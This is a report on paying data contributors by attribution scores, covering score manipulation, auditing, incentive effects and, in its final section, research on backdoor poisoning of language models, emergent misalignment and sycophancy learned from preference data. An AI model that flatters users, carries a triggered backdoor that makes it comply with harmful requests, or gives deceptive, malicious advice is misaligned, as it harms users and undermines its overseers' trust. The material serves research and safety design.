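Leave-one-out scores could be manipulated in the same way. A common defence discards any participant's update that looks too different from the others. It caught the cheat less often than picking one of the ten participants at random would have. The 2024 techniques worked less well in this setting. A cheat who started in last place reached shares of 8.0% and 11.3% with them, compared with 15.5% with the new technique.

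### Data overvaluation

A developer that holds everyone's data can retrain on any part of it. In federated learning, the server has to ask participants to retrain with some of their data left out, and it can't see which data they use. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* that participants can exploit this.

Suppose a hospital supplies two batches of records and the shared model gets 90% of cases right. Without the second batch it would get 88% right, so the batch's leave-one-out score is 2 points. If the hospital uses bad data when it does the comparison run for the server without the second batch, the comparison model might get only 60% right, and the batch would seem to be worth 30 points. This doesn't harm the model the hospital will use, because that model is already finished.

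Leave-one-out, Shapley, Banzhaf and Beta-Shapley scores all have this weakness. Because they satisfy the linearity axiom, participant i's score is a weighted sum of the utilities of all the possible sets of data:

φᵢ = Σ βᵢ(S) × U(S)

The participant gains by making the model better on sets where the weight βᵢ(S) is positive and worse on sets where it is negative. When the server calculates Shapley values batch by batch, the weight is positive if the participant owns a larger share of the batches in the set than of all the batches.

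Zheng and colleagues tested this with three participants, who held 11 or 12 batches between them. In each of 90 runs, they picked one participant at random to cheat. The table shows how much the cheater's score rose when participants held different cases, different facts about the same cases, or both.

| Score | Different cases | Different facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
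| Banzhaf | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Shapley | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Beta-Shapley, Beta(4, 1) | 16% | 0% | 0% |

The leave-one-out percentages are large mainly because the honest scores were close to zero. Beta(4, 1) resisted cheating best. In the last two columns, the cheating participant could only make comparison models worse, and no matter which set it chose, this could not have raised its own Beta(4, 1) score without also raising the other participants' scores. In the first column, it could also improve some comparison models by using more data than the server had asked for.

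Overvaluation can harm the developer as well as the honest participants. When participants held different cases, a model trained on the two batches with the highest honest Shapley values was 89.9% accurate, compared with 83.5% for a model trained on the two batches ranked highest after the cheating.

Zheng and colleagues propose a variant, Truth-Shapley, which also satisfies linearity but weights the sets differently. To value a participant, it compares only models for which each participant supplies either all of its data or none, and then divides that value among the participant's batches. Better performance by any model that includes the participant's data raises the participant's value, so the participant has no reason to make any of them worse, and cheating gained nothing in the tests.

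The proof assumes that each participant believes its full, genuine dataset is the best it could supply. A hospital could still raise its score by keeping its best records out of the real model and using them only in the comparison runs.

Truth-Shapley also treats each participant as a single player, which makes shell companies profitable. The Faithful Group Shapley Value removes that profit by adding up the values of individual items, but participants in federated learning can distort that calculation. A developer that holds all the data can safely use the faithful value. A federated scheme must accept one of these weaknesses unless it can check who owns each participant.

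### Smoothing the scores

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues show that contributors who report their own attribution scores can gain by misreporting them, even without raising the average. In the earlier example, a musician's royalty is either nothing or $2,000, and the musician gets an extra $100 for accepting the risk. By reporting the average score every month, the musician collects a steady $1,000 and keeps the $100 without bearing the risk.

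A musician who removes all the variation from the scores gains half their risk aversion times the variance that the scores add to the payment. A linear contract, which pays a fixed fee plus a fixed rate per point, can't deter this because it pays the same average amount for smooth scores as for uneven ones. Changing the fee or the rate doesn't help unless the developer sets the rate to zero, and then the scores no longer affect pay.

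Other false reports are easier to discourage. Adding random noise to the scores only makes the musician's income riskier. Exaggerating the average is profitable, but less so if the contract makes exaggeration costly, for example through checks and penalties. In the simplest version of the model, doubling that cost halves the exaggeration, but no finite cost eliminates it.

Smoothing is a small problem while attribution is poor. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues find that the most a creator can gain from smoothing, divided by the welfare lost to noisy scores, equals the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05, roughly what they measured for the median artist, a creator can gain at most 0.25% of the welfare loss. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the maximum gain equals the loss, so better attribution would make smoothing more tempting.

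A developer can look for smoothing by testing whether the reported scores vary less than accurate scores would. The test requires a long enough history of scores and a good estimate of how much accurate scores vary. A more reliable remedy is to have someone other than the creator, such as the developer, a collecting society or an auditor, calculate the scores.

### The developer's choices

If a contract fixes the total payment, a developer may not care how the money is split among contributors. But the developer has a stake in the split if it owns some of the training data, favours a business partner, or can move credit from licensed works to data it got for free.

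A developer that sets the rules can influence pay without falsifying any numbers, through its choice of utility function, test set and attribution method. With In-Run Data Shapley, the order in which it uses the data can also affect pay.

The developer can also train a model that favours chosen contributors. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) tried to alter simple image classifiers slightly so that a chosen training photograph had the highest influence score. They tested this on 50 photographs from each of three collections. With a loss of at most 3 percentage points of accuracy, they succeeded for 64% of those from CIFAR-10, 88% from a collection of pets and 74% from a collection of everyday objects. Allowing losses of up to 5.7 points raised the success rates to between 85% and 94%.

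Giving the chosen photograph more weight in training never brought it to the top of the ranking. Yadav and colleagues also prove that for some examples no choice of model can produce the desired score. Their largest classifier had about 206,000 parameters, so the results may not carry over to a language model. But the developer of a large model makes many more choices that outsiders never see.

This manipulation is hard to catch because the developer calculates the scores correctly, so an auditor who repeated the calculation on the finished model would get the same numbers.

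A developer can also keep the scores, or their accuracy, to itself. In a model by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, creators can misjudge how informative the scores are. Creators who overestimate the scores work harder than the royalty justifies, and the developer profits. Those who underestimate them may refuse to license their catalogues. In the model, changing the contract can't fix this, but publishing the measured informativeness can.

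### What an outside auditor would need

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the developer might have done:

| Possible problem | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| The developer made up the scores | Permission to submit test cases and receive scores for them |
| The developer trained the model to favour someone | Access to the training process, or logs of it |
| The developer chose the test set or utility function after seeing who would gain | A dated record of both from before the scoring |
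| The method measures contribution badly | Models retrained without some of the contributors |

Invented influence scores are easy to detect in a simple classifier, because genuine scores follow a strict mathematical pattern that invented ones would be unlikely to fit. Yadav and colleagues show that an auditor could check the pattern without seeing any training data. The check uses a number of test cases roughly proportional to the number of features that describe each image, which was 2,048 for their images.

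Auditing the training process is far more demanding. The auditor would have to confirm that the logs describe the model customers use, and perhaps repeat part of the training. The auditor could then see unexplained changes to the data or settings, but would still have to judge whether they had an innocent purpose.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note that attribution methods such as EK-FAC and TRAK are freely available, so a collecting society with access to the model could calculate scores itself. This would show whether the developer ran the method properly, but not whether the method measures contribution accurately. To test that, an auditor would also want a few models retrained without particular contributors' data. For a large language model, retraining could cost more than the payments in dispute.

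Contributors who know the test set can discard whatever doesn't help with it, even if customers would have found that data useful. But if nobody outside the company ever sees the test set, the developer can pick one that favors its friends' data. To address both problems, the developer could give the test set to the auditor before scoring begins and publish it after paying contributors. It would then need a new test set for the next round.

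### Rules that reward honest data

Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, another ICML paper, designed a payment rule under which contributors expect to earn most by being honest. It applies to Bayesian models, which start with explicit probabilities for how the world might be and update them as data arrive. A trusted mediator holds test data that the contributors have never seen. The value of a dataset D is

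v(D) = log p(T | D) − log p(T)

where T is the hidden test data, p(T) is the probability the model gives to T at the start, and p(T | D) is the probability it gives to T after learning from D.

Because the score is logarithmic, contributors can expect the highest score when they submit truthful data, as with scoring rules for weather forecasts. Suppose a clinic's records imply that 70% of patients recover. If its data lead the model to predict 70%, the clinic expects an average score of −0.61 per patient (using natural logarithms). If it distorts the data so that the model predicts 90%, it expects −0.76, because the score drops sharply for each patient who doesn't recover. With a prediction of 50%, it expects −0.69. The clinic can also expect a lower score if it submits several copies of the same records, since duplicates make the model's predictions overconfident.

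The mediator uses these values as the utility function and pays each contributor its Shapley value or another semivalue. Sim and colleagues prove that honesty is then each contributor's best strategy if it expects the others to be honest. The contributors must also agree on the model and its starting probabilities. Each may submit only one dataset, so someone else has to prevent identity splitting.

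In the main tests, three contributors trained four kinds of model, including one that predicted heart disease. One contributor tried withholding half its data, submitting three copies of it, adding noise or inventing mislabelled examples, but none of these brought a higher reward than submitting the data honestly. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the hidden test data, so that it no longer matched the model's assumptions, withholding data or adding noise sometimes brought a higher reward.

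A fixed budget weakens the guarantee. The proof no longer holds if the mediator scales payments according to what contributors submitted, as it would when dividing the budget in proportion to scores. Setting the scale in advance preserves the proof, but some payments may then exceed the budget. Payments can be capped, but in one test with a cap, a contributor who submitted three copies earned the same as an honest one.

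A mediator with no test data of its own can hold back part of each contributor's data and use it to score the other contributors. It must never score contributors on their own held-back data, because they could make the two parts match. With this method, two equally useful contributors may get slightly different pay.

The proofs don't cover ordinary neural networks, including today's language models. Sim and colleagues suspect that test accuracy, the usual utility function, doesn't strictly reward honesty even when the test set is secret. A contributor could supply data meant to change the model's behaviour without changing its test answers.

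*Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction meant to encourage contributors to state their costs honestly, which ordinary Shapley payments don't do. The auction divides each contributor's stated cost by its data's quality score and estimated contribution. It then buys from the cheapest contributors on this measure until their stated costs use up the budget. Auctions of this type pay each seller the highest cost it could have stated and still made the sale, so overstating the cost gains nothing.

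Suppose two equally useful archives state costs of $40,000 and $50,000, and a developer with a budget of $100,000 buys from both. Each archive is paid the most it could have asked for and still made the sale, which is $50,000 for the cheaper archive and $60,000 for the other. The payments total $110,000, although according to the paper they stay within the budget. The developer would need a stricter rule for choosing sellers to stay within budget.

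Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues prove that contributors have no reason to lie about their costs if outsiders can verify the quality and contribution scores and contributors can't manipulate them. The experiments with altered images cast doubt on the second condition. The paper proposes calculating quality with public, open-source software and publishing the results with timestamps. This would show whether anyone had changed a score after the software produced it, but not whether the contributor had altered the data beforehand.

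The simplest of these remedies is to keep the calculation away from contributors. This prevents score smoothing, and it prevents overvaluation if the developer holds a fixed copy of everyone's data. It works only if whoever does the calculation is honest and competent, which is one reason to prefer a third party, such as Sureel, to the developer. But even a fully independent firm could give an altered photograph a high score by correctly applying the method to the data it received.

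## How payment changes what people produce

Payment by contribution can change how many people supply data, what they make and how carefully they make it, even when they follow every rule.

### How many people join

Suppose that n interchangeable contributors create a total value of √n, and that supplying data costs each of them 0.05. Each newcomer adds less value than the one before, as usually happens when data overlap. Because the contributors are interchangeable, each one's Shapley value is the average, 1/√n.

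| Contributors | Total value | Total cost | Surplus | Shapley pay for each | Added by the last to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0.20 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 225 | 15 | 11.25 | 3.75 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

People join as long as the pay exceeds their cost, so the number of contributors grows to 400. At that point the total cost equals the total value, leaving no net gain. The surplus is largest, at 5, with 100 contributors. The 101st contributor adds slightly less than 0.05 but collects almost 0.10, and the difference comes out of the other contributors' pay. Open fisheries have the same problem, because some of the fish a new boat catches would have been caught by other boats.

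Leave-one-out pay would stop entry at 100 contributors, because each would get only what the last one adds. But those payments would total about 5, and the developer would keep the other half of the value. The efficiency axiom requires that contributors receive the full value, and therefore also attracts too many of them.

The developer could instead use the Shapley value to divide only part of the pot. In this example, paying out half would also stop entry at 100 contributors. Paying out 20% would stop it at 16, with a surplus of only 3.2, and below 5% even the first contributor would lose money. Most disclosed data deals give no share of revenue to the people who made the data, so too little new data is probably a more pressing problem today than too much.

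Data that are useful only in combination can also attract too few contributors. For example, the X-rays and diagnoses are worth $90,000 together and nothing apart. If the hospital must spend $50,000 to prepare its X-rays and the radiologist $10,000 to write the diagnoses, the project is worth doing. But payment by Shapley value would give each of them $45,000, so the hospital would refuse to take part.

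### Working for the test

Payment also encourages contributors to produce whatever the utility function and the test set measure. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which an employer can measure one task well and another badly or not at all. A teacher, for example, can prepare pupils for a standard test and encourage their curiosity. If the school pays for test results, the teacher has a reason to spend less time on curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can then be better than any bonus, provided the teacher would do some of both tasks without a bonus.

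Suppose a medical writer spends five hours on an article explaining textbook facts and another five checking whether the recommended doses are still current. The developer's test uses old exam questions, which cover the facts but not recent changes in dosage. If each hour of explanation adds $30 to the writer's pay and each hour of checking adds nothing, a writer who keeps checking the doses gives up $150 per article.

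Keeping the test set secret would not fully solve this, because contributors can learn from their payments what kind of work pays. The developer could base the utility function on customers' use of the model instead of on an exam. That would cover more of what matters, but customers may not notice a wrong dose either.

More accurate attribution could make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues recommend a higher royalty when the scores follow true contribution more closely. This makes sense if the utility function covers everything the developer wants. If it covers only part, precise scores and a high royalty give contributors a stronger reason to neglect the rest. In the experiment with 22 artists, for example, Zhang and colleagues judged contribution by the model's loss and left listeners' judgments for future work. A musician paid by this standard might earn more by helping the model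 predict its own clips than by making those clips sound better.

Paying for measured contribution draws less effort away from unmeasured work when one kind of work supports the other. For example, a writer who understands a drug well will probably explain it better and also get the dose right. The effect is also weaker when contributors earn most of their income from readers or listeners. The risk is greatest for data that people produce only for training, because no other audience will complain.

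### Effort and volatile royalties

A royalty gives musicians a reason to work harder, but it also exposes them to noisy scores. Zhang and colleagues extend their model of fixed fees and royalties to include effort. If effort multiplies what a catalogue contributes, a musician who works twice as hard also doubles the swings in income. The amount of effort that suits the musician best is

q = ρμ / (Aρ² + γ)

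where ρ is the royalty rate, μ is the average revenue credited to the catalogue at a standard level of effort, and γ is how costly effort is. A is the musician's risk aversion multiplied by the variance of that revenue.

Effort rises with the royalty ρ until ρ reaches √(γ/A), then falls. If A is four times γ, effort peaks at a royalty of 50%, and a royalty of 100% brings no more effort than one of 25%. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that a generous royalty can backfire.

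However, the paper's own numbers make it unlikely that a higher royalty would reduce effort. With the values from its pilot, A is only about 2% of γ, so effort would peak at a royalty of roughly 700%. Royalties in the model can't exceed 100%, so a higher rate always brings more effort. The rate that gives the largest surplus from effort is about 98%, compared with at most 38% under the paper's benchmark for matching pay to contribution.

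That is a much stronger case for royalties than you would expect from the noisy scores alone, but it depends on how burdensome musicians find effort, which an experiment on trained models can't measure. The model also assumes that the scores are right on average and that there is only one kind of effort. If musicians can choose between making better music and making music that scores well, a 98% royalty looks far less attractive.

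### Who leaves first

Many payment schemes offer everyone the same terms, and Zhang and colleagues argue that these schemes lose the most distinctive musicians first. Suppose every musician is offered a contract worth $1,400 after allowing for risk. A musician who could earn $1,200 without licensing would accept, but one who could earn $2,000 would refuse, even if their catalogue would add $10,000 to the developer's income. Offering that musician $2,000 would have left both sides at least as well off as having no deal.

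This result concerns musicians with good alternatives, who aren't always the distinctive ones. Zhang and colleagues assume the two usually go together, because distinctive recordings earn more from streaming and film use. That may be true of a famous singer with an unusual voice, but an experimental composer with 200 listeners is also distinctive and would probably accept the $1,400. The musicians who leave could therefore be popular performers whose style the model can learn from dozens of imitators.

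Losses compound when the catalogues that leave can replace each other, as the two medical publishers' textbooks can. Zhang and colleagues claim that losses compound when several distinctive musicians leave, because a reggae producer and a classical composer together make possible combinations that neither could supply alone. But if two catalogues are worth $90,000 together and nothing apart, losing one costs $90,000 and losing the other as well costs nothing more. A developer should therefore worry most about a uniform offer that drives away everyone who works in the same style.

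### Fake streams and mass-produced songs

Music streaming shows how a shared pool of money can be exploited when it pays for something that is cheap to produce and easy to count. Streaming services pay royalties according to how often people play each song. Michael Smith used AI to make hundreds of thousands of songs and had automated accounts play them. Compton (2026), in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, reports that Smith ran up to 10,000 such accounts at a time and collected more than $8 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026), he pleaded guilty in March 2026 and was sentenced in October, in the department's first criminal case over AI-assisted streaming fraud.

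According to The Washington Times (2026), prosecutors said Smith needed so many songs because the services would have noticed a huge number of plays for just one. The accounts played his songs 80.9 million times in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Spread over 200,000 songs, that would be only about 13 plays a day for each. Music Business Worldwide reports that Smith had once estimated that 661,440 plays a day would earn over $1.2 million a year, or about half a cent per play. The collective that distributes one type of US streaming royalty says it identified the fraud early and stopped its share of the money from reaching him.

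Deezer, a French streaming service, says it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays, and up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. Deezer leaves fraudulent plays out of its royalty calculations. In July 2026 it also began deleting AI-generated tracks that people had used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

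These figures come from Deezer, which sells the software that detects AI music and so has an interest in showing that the problem is large. Some of the uploads also have a real audience. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists.

The comparison with training data holds best for schemes that pay according to what customers generate or play. Suppose a music generator has 1,000 customers who each pay $20 a month and make 100 songs, and the developer pools this income and divides it according to each work's influence on all the songs. A musician opens one more account and generates 10,000 songs in his own style, and his catalogue accounts for 40% of the influence on each. He pays $20 and collects about $728. The developer could prevent this by dividing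 each customer's $20 only among the works that influenced that customer's songs, in which case the musician would get back $8.

The comparison with streaming is weaker for the mass-produced songs themselves. A streaming service pays the same for each play whether the song is dull or good, but a song from which the model learned nothing new would earn almost nothing under an accurate contribution score. A scheme that pays per item would still pay for that song.

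Noisy scores can also make filler profitable. Suppose one owner submits 10,000 worthless tracks, and errors give each one a score of +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the developer sets each negative score to zero, the tracks earn about 5,000 points in total. If it instead adds up the scores first and sets the total to zero only when it is negative, the tracks earn about 40 points on average. Adding the scores first therefore removes most of the reward for filler, at least when one owner submits all of it and the errors are unrelated.

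### Writing for AI systems

Website owners already write for AI search engines. In 2023, Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues tested ways of rewriting pages so that these search engines would use more of them, a practice they called generative engine optimization. Adding quotations, statistics or citations increased a page's visibility in the answers by up to about 40%, while repeating keywords did little. When they added citations to the pages, pages ranked fifth in the search results more than doubled their visibility and top-ranked pages lost about 30%, so part of the gain came at other sites' expense.

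Quotations and sources can also make a page more useful to readers. But adding a statistic is easier than checking that it is correct, and the reward may be the same.

These experiments concern retrieval, where a website owner can change a page and soon see whether the answers change. With training, a contributor might wait months for the next model and still not know whether a higher payment came from better writing or from noise. So people would probably learn to write for a training score more slowly than they learned to write for search engines, unless the developer sent them detailed scores.

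### Synthetic data sold as human work

AI-generated text costs almost nothing to produce, so a developer that pays well for human writing will also receive AI text passed off as human. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues paid crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that the workers used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The study involved only 44 workers, but their motive, to finish faster for the same pay, was fairly ordinary.

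Researchers have worried that AI-generated data could cause model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on human text, trained the next version on its output, and repeated this for several generations. The models got worse, losing the rare parts of the original data first. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the human text in every round.

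Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in the same year that developers usually add synthetic text to their old data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, they showed that if each generation's data replaces the last, the test error after n generations is n times the original error. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original. Their tests on small language and image models were consistent with this. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, however, found in their own model that as little as 1% synthetic data in a corpus could stop performance from improving as the corpus grew.

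Developers now deliberately train on a lot of synthetic data, often after checking it, for example by running code to see whether it works. Paid contributors therefore seem unlikely to cause a general collapse as long as developers keep their human data and filter what they buy. Undisclosed synthetic data is still a problem because the developer can't treat it differently from human writing. The developer pays the price of human writing for text it could have generated itself, and if the text paraphrases someone else's work, the original author's Shapley payment may fall, as it would if the work were copied.

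The damage could be worst in small languages, which have little human writing to outweigh the imitations. Brian Thompson and colleagues found in 2024 that machine translations already made up a large part of the web's text in many such languages. A bonus for rare languages could bring in more machine-translated text.

### Volunteers

Payment might also discourage people who now write for free. In a 2000 study, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had Israeli school pupils collect donations for charity. Pupils who received 1% of what they collected brought in less than unpaid pupils. Those who received 10% collected more than the 1% group, but no more than the unpaid pupils. One explanation is that a small payment made pupils see collecting as a badly paid job rather than a good deed.

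Other evidence is more favourable to payment. Nicola Lacetera and colleagues reported in 2013 that nearly all the rewards tested in real blood donation campaigns had increased donations, although economists had long feared that rewards would discourage donors. The effect of a reward seems to depend on its size and on how people understand it.

Neither case shows what would happen if developers paid Wikipedia's editors by contribution, which nobody seems to have tried. The pupils' results are worrying because a single editor's payment would usually be tiny. Wikipedia's editors also revise and delete each other's sentences. If pay depended on whose sentences reached the corpus, an editor would have a financial reason to replace a colleague's good paragraph with their own.

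Paying the project instead of individual contributors avoids much of this. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, already sells large companies faster and more convenient access to its content, and the money supports the foundation, not individual editors. Open Future's proposed European fund would pay for the upkeep of open knowledge projects. Some volunteers may still object to working for free on something a company pays for, but they wouldn't be competing with each other for the money.

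### Work that free use would starve

Free use can drive away volunteers too. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where people had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Answers from Stack Overflow had helped teach models to program. As people ask the models instead, the site gains fewer new answers for later models to learn from.

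Professional websites have a similar problem, because they earn money from visitors and an AI answer can make the visit unnecessary. In June 2025, the head of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, said that OpenAI's software read about 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent back. Some sites have responded by blocking this software or by putting their work behind a paywall.

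Suppose a site that reviews medical equipment costs $60,000 a year to run and earns $80,000 from advertising. If AI answers cut its income to $40,000, it will close. A payment of $20,000 a year would keep it open, and if its new reviews add $50,000 a year to developers' income, both sides gain. But if five developers use the reviews, each would prefer the other four to pay, which is an argument for a shared fund or a common licence.

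A payment increases supply only if the producer would otherwise stop, cut back or close the archive. Governments will keep publishing statistics and scientists will keep writing papers because someone else pays them to. A contribution score can't distinguish these cases from a struggling review site, since it measures how much the data contributed to a model, not whether the data would exist without the payment. Paying scientists by contribution may still be fair, but it's a wasteful way to increase the amount of research they produce.

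Payment by contribution should encourage more work on subjects that few people cover than a flat rate would. Suppose a subject with n equal contributors is worth w√n, where w is its importance to customers. The contributors have equal Shapley values, so each earns w/√n. If English cookery has a w of 100 and 10,000 contributors, each earns 1. If Faroese grammar has a w of 2 and one contributor, that person earns 2. The next writer would earn more by choosing Faroese grammar, where two contributors would each earn about 1.41, even though customers care 50 times as much about cookery.

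This works only if the utility function includes Faroese. If the test has no Faroese questions, w is zero and the grammarian earns nothing. If the developer weights subjects by revenue, w might be 0.5 instead of 2, and the writer would choose cookery. A small contributor's score is also likely to be very noisy, so someone deciding whether to spend two years on a grammar couldn't count on the money. A developer or public fund that wants the grammar could commission it for a fixed fee and have a Faroese speaker check the result.

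## Whether paid contributors could make models less safe

Paying by measured contribution could make a model less safe if harmful data scores well, if open submission lets someone plant such data, or if contributors oppose safety filters that would cut their income. Experiments have shown that a small amount of bad data can harm a model. But none of the experiments described below paid anyone for data, so the claim that payment would attract more bad data is supported only by reasoning. The concern about filters has the least evidence.

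### Popular but harmful data

A developer that measures contribution by usage would pay for data that keeps customers coming back, which may include data that teaches the model to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the chatbot flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Nobody's pay depended on those ratings, but a payment rule that used them as its utility function would have rewarded contributors for data that encouraged the same behaviour.

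Counting capability instead of usage has a different weakness, because the developer would pay for dangerous text as it would for any other text that raises the test score. If the test covers virology, that could include a text that would help someone make a virus more infectious.

The same dataset can make a model both more useful and more harmful. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote for training chatbots. The model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 38 to 67. Its "evil" score, which an AI judge assigned on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they fine-tuned the model on only the 5% of the data that their fastest method ranked as safest, it still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8.

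These evil scores are all low, so the experiment provides little evidence about serious harm. It does suggest that much of the harm was avoidable, but a developer that paid only for better instruction-following would give contributors no reason to avoid it.

### Subtracting harm from the score

The obvious correction is to measure harm as well and subtract it:

score = contribution to usage − w × contribution to harm

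Here w is the weight the developer gives to harm. Since the Shapley value is linear, the developer can calculate each contributor's effect on usage and on harm separately, and change w later without training any more models. Suppose a contributor adds 10 to usage and 4 to harm. Their score is 6 if w is 1, 0 if w is 2.5, and −2 if w is 3.

The mathematics does not determine w, so someone has to choose how much usage offsets one unit of harm. A developer that earns money from usage has a reason to choose a low value.

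An average harm score can also miss the worst harms. A text that affects almost no conversations but helps one user in a million to build a weapon adds almost nothing to the average. The developer would do better to refuse that kind of data than to put a price on it.

Sometimes no single contributor causes the harm. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, looked for the origin of sycophancy in OLMo 3, an open language model. They asked it factual questions, then told it that its correct answers were wrong. It gave in 12% of the time before it was trained on pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better, and 32% afterwards.

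The pairs contained no obvious examples of giving in. A search found only 11 conversations, 0.004% of the dataset, in which a user corrected a fact, and most of those users were asking for a reasonable update. The problem came mainly from the models that had written the answers. In about half of the dataset, one model had written every preferred answer and another every rejected one, and the first gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the second. A model trained on only this half gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, making the other model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

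Training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase, so most of the harm came from comparing the two sets of answers. If two companies had sold the developer those sets, a harm score would have to assign part of that harm to the company whose model was less sycophantic.

### Who would collect a negative payment

A contributor with a score of −2 would owe the developer money, but the developer would struggle to find someone who had supplied harmful data under a false name. Burnat and Davidson rule out negative payments only for accounts whose contribution is zero or more, which leaves open what should happen to accounts with a negative contribution.

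If the developer sets negative payments to zero, as the Shapley Royalty Share does, much of the deterrent disappears. A contributor who already does more harm than good is paid nothing, and would still be paid nothing after doing ten times as much harm.

Because payments can't fall below zero, owners can also earn more by splitting their data. Suppose an archive has a good part that adds 8 to usage and nothing to harm, and a bad part that adds 2 to usage and 4 to harm, and that the archive's scores are the sums of its parts' scores. If harm has a weight of 1, the owner would get 6 for the whole archive. If the owner submitted the parts under two names, they would get 8 for the good part and zero, instead of −2, for the bad one.

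The developer could hold back part of each payment for a year or two and deduct for any harm it discovers in that time. This would work for a publisher with a long contract, but a student who needs the money this month might prefer to sell elsewhere.

### Poisoned documents

Harm-adjusted scores include only the harm that someone measures, and data poisoning is often designed to avoid measurement. A poisoner might plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so tests without the trigger won't reveal it.

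The largest study of such attacks on pretraining is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents intended to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

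The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. People had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

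Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, using a more dangerous backdoor: a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned models did about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard benchmarks, and they still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

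A contribution score based on such benchmarks would therefore treat the poisoned documents as ordinary text. If a developer divided $100 million among contributors in proportion to how much text each supplied to the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus, the poisoner would collect about $160. The money is unlikely to be the motive, but a market that accepts data from anyone would give a poisoner a way to get documents into the training data.

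The study has important limits. Writing gibberish is easy to teach and not very useful to an attacker. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that makes a model a safe assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

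### Careless contributors

Contributors can also do harm without intending to. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models then began to give malicious advice and deceive users in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that this didn't happen with secure code, or with insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material.

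If the developer's test checks only whether programs run, a freelancer has no financial reason to spend time making them secure, just as the medical writer had none to check doses.

Training data other than insecure code can also make a model misaligned. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. They asked it 44 questions, many on other subjects, and about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the examples, fewer than 300, produced about the same rate.

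One careless contributor could easily supply 300 examples. But the models in that experiment were trained only on bad advice, whereas a commercial developer would mix it with a lot of good data. In Kowal and colleagues' experiments, half the examples were harmless, and the model trained on a mixture of secure and insecure code had an evil score of only about 1 out of 100. Mixing in good data therefore seems to protect a model in some cases.

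### Data that is harmless until someone adds more

In other cases, adding good data makes the problem worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists in response to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A model trained only on them never answered in German, but after the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, it answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

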